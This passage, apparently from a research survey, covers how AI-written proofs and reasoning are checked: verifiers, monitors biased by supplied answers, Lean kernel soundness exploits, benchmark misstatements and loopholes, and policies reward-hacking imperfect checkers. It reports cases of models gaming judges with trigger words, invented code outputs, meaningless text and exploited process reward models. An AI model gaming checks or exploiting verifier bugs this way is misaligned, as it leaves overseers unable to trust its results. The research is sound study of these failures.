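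The verifier can earn full reward under this scheme by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that don't exist. The team therefore had experts rate the verifier's criticisms and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on the ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a correct score with invented faults no longer earned full reward. The verifier's average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they aren't an independent measure of the improvement.

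The team then trained the proof writer to submit both a proof and an assessment of that proof. Leaving out the format requirement, its reward is

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s′* − *s*|)*q*,

where *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the writer's own score for it, and *q* is the rating of the writer's assessment. A writer with a fatally flawed proof gets 0.24 if it describes the flaws accurately, and nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The writer therefore gains most by finding and fixing its errors before it submits.

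As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. The team ran the verifier several times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check every reported fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported fault held up, the proof received a score of 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and when the team checked its labels, they agreed well with expert judgement.

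By the end, a single model could both write and judge proofs. For the hardest contest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and judged each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to fix the faults it had found, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks.

Mathematicians graded the top-scoring proof for each problem. They found that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal results. In the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it fully solved 11 of 12 problems and scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

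Requiring 64 passes is a powerful filter if the checks fail independently. An error each check catches only 20% of the time would pass all 64 with probability 0.8⁶⁴, less than one in a million. But an error the model never recognizes would pass any number of checks. The contest results suggest that few such errors got through, although they cover only 24 problems and give no false positive rate. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

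### Monitors that know the answer

People who test monitors often give them the correct final answer. This could help a monitor find mistakes in the reasoning, or merely let it check the conclusion. The difference matters because right answers often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026).

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Three frontier models wrote the solutions in numbered steps. Physicists annotated most of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the final labels. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step.

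Eight monitors averaged 63.7% balanced accuracy at telling flawed solutions from sound ones when they weren't given the correct answer. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 84.4%, flagging 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones. Supplying the correct answer raised the average to 79.6%, although the prompt warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A program that only compared each final answer with the correct one would have scored 88.8% on the same solutions.

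Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8 points. With only 24 such solutions, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so there may have been no real decline. Only two of the 24 had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. The others had errors that were corrected later in the solution or didn't affect the result.

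A second experiment gave stronger evidence because it changed only the supplied answer. The researchers gave seven monitors solutions with wrong final answers and told them those answers were correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them without an answer and 19% with the false one. Monitors with no answer found the exact first error in 177 cases. When given the false answer, they passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

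The researchers also paired sound solutions with a false answer that contradicted them. The monitor's flag rate rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases it placed the error in a middle step instead of the conclusion. A written criticism that names a specific step is therefore weak evidence that the step is wrong.

A monitor can reasonably give weight to a reliable answer. However, Yeadon and colleagues examined the published reference answers to 99 questions and judged 16 of them wrong or physically defective. Seeing even a correct answer may make a monitor more willing to accept a bad link in the argument.

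### Length, difficulty and rarity

None of these studies varies the length of an argument while keeping its difficulty fixed. Mahdavi and colleagues also removed all proofs longer than 10,000 tokens, which were all incorrect. Their clearest result on long arguments comes from judging steps separately. On 429 contest proofs, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 79% of the valid proofs when it judged each proof as a whole, but only 36% when it had to approve every step. The share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 74% to 89%. This pattern is expected if errors compound across steps. Peyronnet and colleagues saw a similar drop in a February 2026 round of LemmaBench, where GPT-5 accepted 106 of 358 proofs when it judged them as wholes but only 55 when it judged them step by step.

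A strong judge may avoid much of this loss on short arguments. When Yeadon and colleagues showed Fable 5 the physics solutions one step at a time, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound ones, roughly the same share as when it was given whole solutions. The flawed solutions typically had only 10 to 13 steps, so the result is weak evidence about chains of 50.

Few attempted proofs of hard problems are valid, so the effect of difficulty on a judge's results is hard to separate from the effect of having few valid proofs. With the same prompt, 74% of the proofs GPT-OSS-120B accepted from a set of 429 contest proofs were valid, compared with 46% of those it accepted from another collection, drawn from the 2025 Olympiads and a university contest. Valid proofs were scarcer in the second collection, so the share would have fallen even if the model had checked both sets equally well.

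A useful judge can become a poor one simply because fewer of the proofs it checks are valid. Grayzel's unanimous rule accepted about 7% of the invalid proofs in a set where 34% of the proofs were valid. If only 5% were valid and the rule's error rates stayed the same, more than 60% of the proofs it accepted would be invalid.

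## How far can a proof checker be trusted?

A learned judge's small errors at single links can add up over a long chain, but a proof kernel can check a proof with millions of steps as reliably as one with two. The kernel checks only whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement. Its result can mislead people if the kernel has a bug, the software around it misreports the result, or the formal statement isn't the one they intended. All three have happened. Lean's developers have made kernel bugs much less of a worry, and simple precautions deal with most of the errors in the surrounding software. People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one.

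### How Lean checks a proof

Lean translates each proof into a proof term, which spells out every step, and Lean's kernel checks that term. Nobody needs to trust the other parts of Lean, which search for steps and build the term. As *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) explains for its own Lean proofs in algebra, such tools may miss a proof or produce one that the kernel rejects, but they can't make a false theorem pass.

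Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (h₁ : p → q) (h₂ : q → r) (hp : p) : r :=
  h₂ (h₁ hp)
```

The first line is the statement. It takes any three propositions *p*, *q* and *r*, a proof *h₁* that *p* implies *q*, a proof *h₂* that *q* implies *r*, and a proof *hp* of *p*. It concludes *r*. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "*p* implies *q*" as a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*, so the kernel only has to check that each function receives the right kind of input:

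1. *h₁* needs a proof of *p*, and *hp* is one, so *h₁ hp* is a proof of *q*.
2. *h₂* needs a proof of *q*, and *h₁ hp* is one, so the whole expression is a proof of *r*.
3. The statement concludes *r*, so the kernel accepts the proof.

The kernel would have rejected *h₁ (h₂ hp)*, because *h₂* needs a proof of *q* and *hp* proves *p*. Here the kernel checks that neighbouring links fit together, like the check that catches a stale approval in a software release.

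A proof checker's verdict is as reliable for a long proof as for a short one, though the long proof takes more time and memory to check. If every rule yields only true conclusions from true premises, a proof that starts from true premises has a true conclusion whether it takes two steps or a million. The kernel also applies the rules the same way each time, so it has no random error rate that could compound.

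If Lean accepts a proof, the proved statement follows from Lean's axioms, given the Lean definitions of its terms. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of integer multiplication. If Lean's definition of it were wrong, a theorem that appears to be about multiplication would be about some other operation.

Lean can also list the axioms behind any theorem. The theorem above uses none, while most mathematics uses some or all of three standard ones. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026) relies on exactly those three, even though the proof includes 3,524 batches of calculation. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) adds 1,215 axioms to the standard ones, because compiled code did its large calculations outside the kernel. Anyone who relies on that theorem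 has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

An author can use the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof step. Lean then includes a special axiom, `sorryAx`, in its list of the axioms the theorem depends on. A program can read this list and reject any theorem that depends on `sorryAx`.

### Proofs too long to read

Formal proofs used to take years of human work. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. A few days later, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and released a Lean version with it. The proof shows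 that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*.

Few people will ever read 13 million lines of Lean, so confidence in such a proof depends almost entirely on the checker and the theorem statement.

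### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. One such bug makes every statement provable, because a contradiction implies every statement. In Lean, anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, a built-in statement that should have no proof, can then prove anything.

Lean's users found very few of these bugs for many years. According to Breitner, this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes (2026) describe it as a minor threat. An attacker would have needed to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat.

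The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture predicts that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof exploited a gap in Lean's kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated data-type definitions. He calls this a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, and the developers posted a fix an hour after the report.

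The same false proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's bug had become public shortly before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

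Lean (2026) acknowledged in the notes for the fix that this bug also got past comparator, a tool for checking Lean proofs from untrusted sources. According to Lean's notes on the August fixes, some soundness bugs required malicious code next to the kernel, but others got past comparator too unless the user also ran an external checker.

In September, the developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel, and the third was in the memory management of the software the kernel runs on. All three needed a deliberately constructed input, so Lean (2026) considers them a danger only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. A developer who rewards a model for every proof the kernel accepts is checking proofs from an untrusted source.

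### Several kernels, or a smaller one

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) blames the Collatz episode on Lean's design. Paulson writes the blog *Machine Logic* and has worked for decades on Isabelle, a rival proof assistant. Lean's kernel contains general rules for defining data types, and the bug was in the code for those rules. Isabelle derives such definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake in a derivation can't introduce a contradiction. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the even simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4 to people who care most about soundness.

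Paulson also objects to storing proof terms. In an older design by Robin Milner, the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to record the steps. Proof terms use a lot of memory, and their supposed advantage is that a second program can check them. Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and nanoda had just failed to catch this one.

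De Moura's account, published two days later, gave some evidence that a second checker does help. An OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Of the three September problems, nanoda accepted the false proof based on one, caught two exploits based on another, and was immune to the third because it doesn't run on Lean's own software. These tests all used known exploits, so they show that a second checker can catch kernel errors, but not that one has ever stopped a false proof that people were relying on.

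De Moura's main argument for independent kernels is that the Collatz proof needed two different bugs in two programs. He also rejects a suggestion to restrict the programming features that the exploit used, because an attacker can bypass them and tamper with stored files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proof terms wherever they come from. Proof terms allow the check to run in a process separate from whatever produced the proof.

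The protection a second kernel adds depends on how much it differs from the first and on who writes the proofs. The checker lean4lean had the same gap as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Two unrelated kernels are very unlikely to fail on the same honest proof. But an attacker or a policy in training may be able to test proofs against both kernels and search for one that both wrongly accept. Adding more kernels makes this search harder, and Lean (2026) argues in a presentation that disagreements between kernels also expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. Breitner counts 36 checkers now in a public collection.

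A more thorough remedy is to prove that a kernel never accepts a false statement. *Lean4Lean* (2024) began such a project and found one soundness bug, but in summer 2026 its proof did not yet cover the kind of definition behind the Collatz bug. Breitner instead supervised Anthropic's Claude as it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that the kernel is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that "consistent" means whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a way to interpret it as a set of true statements about sets. No such interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`.

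That guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The set theory used for the model must itself be consistent. This concerns the foundations of mathematics more than the software.
- The proof about con-leche must be correct. The official Lean kernel checked it, so the argument is partly circular. An accidental error here seems unlikely, since the bugs of 2026 generally took deliberate effort to exploit.
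- The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program must work properly. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would have to exploit similar bugs in two unrelated compilers to pass both versions.

The verified kernel, con-leche, is also fast. It executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and can check Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. When the Riemann proof appeared, people who wanted to check it turned to con-leche.

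A kernel bug is now one of the less likely sources of error in a proof that passes both con-leche and its Rust version. But de Moura acknowledges that the current method of passing proofs to external kernels doesn't scale to the largest AI-written proofs, and one project already has more than 50 million lines.

### Errors in the surrounding software

Researchers who test AI provers often count a proof as correct if its Lean file compiles and doesn't contain the word `sorry`, without checking the kernel's result directly. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug that made this test unreliable in Lean versions before 4.20. One of Lean's search commands could report success without having found a proof, and without Lean giving its usual warning. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, passed because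 of this bug.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happens. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on 659 university-level competition problems, using a version of Lean that still had the bug. They then used Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that compiled, and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Solved after the audit |
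|---|---|---|---|
| Writing whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Writing whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With guided search and 128 attempts, 43% of the apparent solutions were false positives. Increasing whole-proof attempts from 32 to 128 appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of those gains was real.

The kernel had not accepted a false theorem in any of these cases. The list of axioms showed that each proof was incomplete, but the evaluation program hadn't checked it. The same audit found no such proofs from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, under the same conditions.

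Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. He was answering the worry that an agent might choose to hunt for a bug instead of writing the proof. The DeepSeek results are compatible with his observation, since DeepSeek-Prover-V2 may just have repeated a pattern that happened to compile, without deliberately looking for a bug.

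Ammanamanchi and colleagues make the much stronger prediction that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The clean records of the other two models suggest that exploitation isn't inevitable, at least for a given loophole. But the precautions require so little effort that developers should take them anyway. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend an up-to-date version of Lean, a check of the axiom list for every proof, and a ban on calculations outside the kernel unless there is a good reason for them. Problem files also shouldn't contain their own axioms. If a file declares the desired result as an axiom, a model can "prove" it by citing the declaration.

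### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Even a perfect kernel can't tell what the person who wrote a statement meant by it. Fermat's Last Theorem asserts that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, writing in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

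```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ means the whole numbers including 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement, but nobody will be able to prove it, so someone should notice the mistake.

A misstatement that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench required a number to be the smallest period of a sequence, the shortest distance after which it repeats. The Lean version allowed a period of 0, which every sequence trivially has, so the problem's conditions contradicted each other and anything could be proved from them. In another case that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe, the AI system Aristotle proved a version of one of Paul Erdős's open problems that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until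 Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their programs examined 13 released versions, with about 10,000 statements in total, and raised 4,833 warnings. Many concerned Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In Lean, for instance, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 if the numbers are natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without any visible error.

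For 398 of the warnings, the programs could prove that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. These counts don't give an error rate, because several of the versions share the same problems, and 208 of the 398 came from one release of a single collection. In the largest collection, FormalMath, the programs proved 141 faults among 5,560 problems. The 141 don't include statements that are valid theorems but not the intended ones, because no such program can detect those.

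Faulty statements can make a prover's score too low or too high. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable problems by hand and tested two provers that had solved none of the originals. One solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another collection, many of the original statements had been too weak, and the provers the researchers tested scored lower on a corrected edition than on the original.

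They also asked language models to compare 92 formal statements with the original problems. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. It was much better at noticing missing conditions than mistranslated claims. A learned judge like this can be used to choose which statements a person should check first, but it can't replace the person.

### Checking AI-written Lean code

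In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard proposes several tests for such releases, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who learned that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume it did.

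Comparing the statements is often easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but it becomes hard when the statement depends on new definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions its statement relies on take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for a complete list of groups, since a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false, but a successful proof doesn't rule out a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove.

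Buzzard's next test is whether the code compiles, which an outsider may be unable to check. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He would not comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

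### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A paper and its Lean code can also state the same theorem but prove it differently. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with the Lean version and found that the Lean version isn't a faithful translation. One lemma in the written proof controls the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean lemma needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also replaces an estimate of the fluid's pressure with a different one, proved by a different argument.

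The same paper gives a simpler example of how this can happen. An argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1 wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. If the only test is whether the kernel accepts a proof of the statement, a repaired argument passes just as a faithful translation would.

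Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the formal theorem, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they argue that the Lean code can't certify it, so it still needs ordinary review. This matters a great deal to a developer who wants to reward a model for sound written reasoning, because the kernel might be checking a proof that the model's reasoning never contained.

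Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in principle. They prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, predicting whether any given program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can solve. But this result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't predict how often a translator will make mistakes on ordinary papers.

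Whether OpenAI proved the theorem people wanted is a separate controversy. The Lean code establishes a breakdown for fluids under an external force, as *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) notes. Joseph Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof seems eligible for the problem's million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Mathematicians will have to settle that by deciding what the prize problem was meant to cover.

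## Which checker errors does training exploit?

Every kind of checker makes mistakes or depends on software that does. How much a mistake harms training depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to cause it. Random mistakes mostly just slow learning down. But if a checker always accepts a particular kind of invalid output, training can teach the policy to produce little else, even if that kind was rare at the start.

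### Random errors

Suppose a checker accepts each invalid output with probability *a* and rejects each valid one with probability *b*, whatever the output contains. With rewards of 1 and 0, a valid output earns 1 − *b* on average and an invalid one earns *a*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*,

which equals 1 for a perfect checker.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward. If a share *p* of the outputs is valid, the expected mean is *a* + *Jp*, which leaves an average of *J*(1 − *p*) for valid outputs and −*Jp* for invalid ones. With a perfect checker, these values would be 1 − *p* and −*p*, so random errors multiply both by *J*.

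With a false positive rate of 0.10 and a false negative rate of 0.20, *J* is 0.70. If a quarter of the outputs are valid, the mean reward is 0.275. GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward, so valid outputs average +0.525 instead of the +0.75 they would get with a perfect checker, and invalid ones average −0.175 instead of −0.25. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change slightly, and the resulting gap between valid and invalid outputs is 68% of what a perfect checker would give.

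In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out what this does over a whole training run. In their idealized model, valid outputs take over whenever *J* is positive, but more slowly when *J* is lower. At *J* = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. At zero, training does not tend to improve the policy, and below zero the policy gets steadily worse. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python with random errors in its rewards, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

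By this reasoning, even a poor judge of long chains could be usable for training. The judge in the earlier 50-link example accepted 36% of valid chains and 3.7% of chains with one bad link, so its *J* is about 0.33. If its errors were random, training would take about three times as long as with a perfect judge.

Random errors can also lower the final accuracy. Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty, random errors leave the policy at a strictly worse end point, because they weaken the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty.

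In a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, training multiplies the odds of a valid output by *e*^(*J*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If 25% of outputs are valid at the start and β is 0.25, the final share is 95% with a perfect checker (*J* = 1) and 85% with *J* = 0.7. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.05, both shares are above 99.9%.

Real policies vary more than the formula suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that *J* was only 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with correct rewards, while a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed. Claims that a cheap, imperfect checker is good enough for training rest largely on experiments with random errors like these.

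### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The formula uses fixed values of *a* and *b*, but these can change as training changes the policy, so a high *J* at the start does not guarantee a high *J* later. Suppose a checker accepts every output containing a certain word, and 1% of invalid outputs contain it at the start. If the checker makes no other errors, its measured false positive rate is 1% and *J* is 0.99. But an invalid output with the word gets the same reward as a valid one, so training can make the word more common. Once every output contains it, the false positive rate is 100%, *J* is zero and all outputs get the same reward.

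In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it depends on what the output contains. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. They added several kinds of errors to an exact arithmetic checker and trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model got right after 500 training steps.

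| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
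| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repeated words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. False negatives that the policy can't avoid are worse. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing from that subject.

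When the checker accepted near misses, the policy learned to give answers close enough to pass. After about 50 steps, nearly every output earned the full reward, which left the policy little to learn from. The team then made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse policies, so a lower initial error rate doesn't necessarily make a checker better for training.

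The two trigger words had such different effects because the policies learned a different habit with each one. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote something like Python code and then invented the result of running it. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. They score each output against its group using its true correctness, then average the scores of the outputs that contain the trigger. A negative value means those outputs are wrong more often than the others. They trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. "Reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of outputs at the start. Training on it reduced accuracy to 2%, because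 the policy ended up repeating its instructions. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs at the start. That policy reached 89% accuracy, and its example solution no longer used the phrase. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to stall training below its normal level, whether they were common or rare.

A trigger also has to work reliably for training to exploit it. When "python" earned the reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. When it worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. One likely reason is that a wrong answer with the trigger then earned 0.5 on average, while a policy that learned the arithmetic could earn nearly 1. If this holds for learned judges, a mistake a judge makes every time is much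 more dangerous than one it makes occasionally.

Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. A third model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the error that ruined the other two did not harm it.

Switching to an exact checker for every tenth step largely repaired the runs that had stalled, but preventing a collapse required an exact check at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

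All of these errors were artificial, and the task was simple. The pattern did hold in repeat runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Answer checkers with a judge behind them

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied naturally occurring errors in three rule-based programs that developers use in mathematics training to compare a model's final answer with a stored one. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and these agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

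On answers from a strong reasoning model, the programs' precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was above 99%. Their recall, the share of right answers they accepted, averaged 86% for the simplest program and about 92% and 93% for the other two. A typical mistake was rejecting 45° when the stored answer was π/4. Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, and on general science questions every program accepted less than 60% of the right answers.

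The team added a small language model after the rules to recover some of these answers. It checked only the answers that the rules had rejected, so it couldn't overturn a correct acceptance. A seven-billion-parameter policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone. The combination took 25.7% more training time, but training longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap.

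The team then tried to improve the judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on fixed data but worse for training the policy. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The best version of the policy from this run scored only 55.6. On a second set of training problems, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the policy trained with the rules alone.

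The policy did not learn to exploit the original judge this way in training, although similar tricks often fooled the judge in direct tests. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to discover them. If so, one successful training run is poor evidence that a judge will be safe with a stronger policy.

Both versions of this judge wrote out their reasoning before their verdict. The team also tried xVerify-3B, a judge trained to give its verdict directly. Throughout the policy's training, xVerify-3B's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and the policy's score on a hard contest benchmark peaked in the final steps. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge that writes first gives the policy more text to influence, and that training on verdicts alone may teach a judge to ignore irrelevant features of an answer.

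Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that judges do better when they reason in writing, which seems to conflict with Huang's result, but the tasks were different. Huang's judges compared two short answers, which takes few successive steps of computation, while Zhang's had to follow whole solutions. Also, no policy was being trained against Zhang's judges.

The result for xVerify-3B is also a single comparison between judges that differed in size and training data. Another fine-tuned judge that writes out its reasoning raised the policy's score on the second set of problems from 58.7 to 60.6. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of open-ended writing in which policies exploited judges of every size that gave direct verdicts. Policies also learned to write text that fooled both the judges that reasoned and the stronger judge that measured quality.

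A direct verdict seems better for comparing short answers. For a long argument, a judge may need to write out its reasoning to be accurate at all. The only convincing test of such a judge is to train a policy against it while a separate measure tracks the policy's true performance. Researchers have also found that learned judges can respond to wording, length and style that have no bearing on whether an output is valid.

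### Training on process reward models

A process reward model scores every step in a chain, but a policy trained on those scores can earn high rewards while getting nearly all its answers wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. They repeated the training with a second reward model and summarize the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

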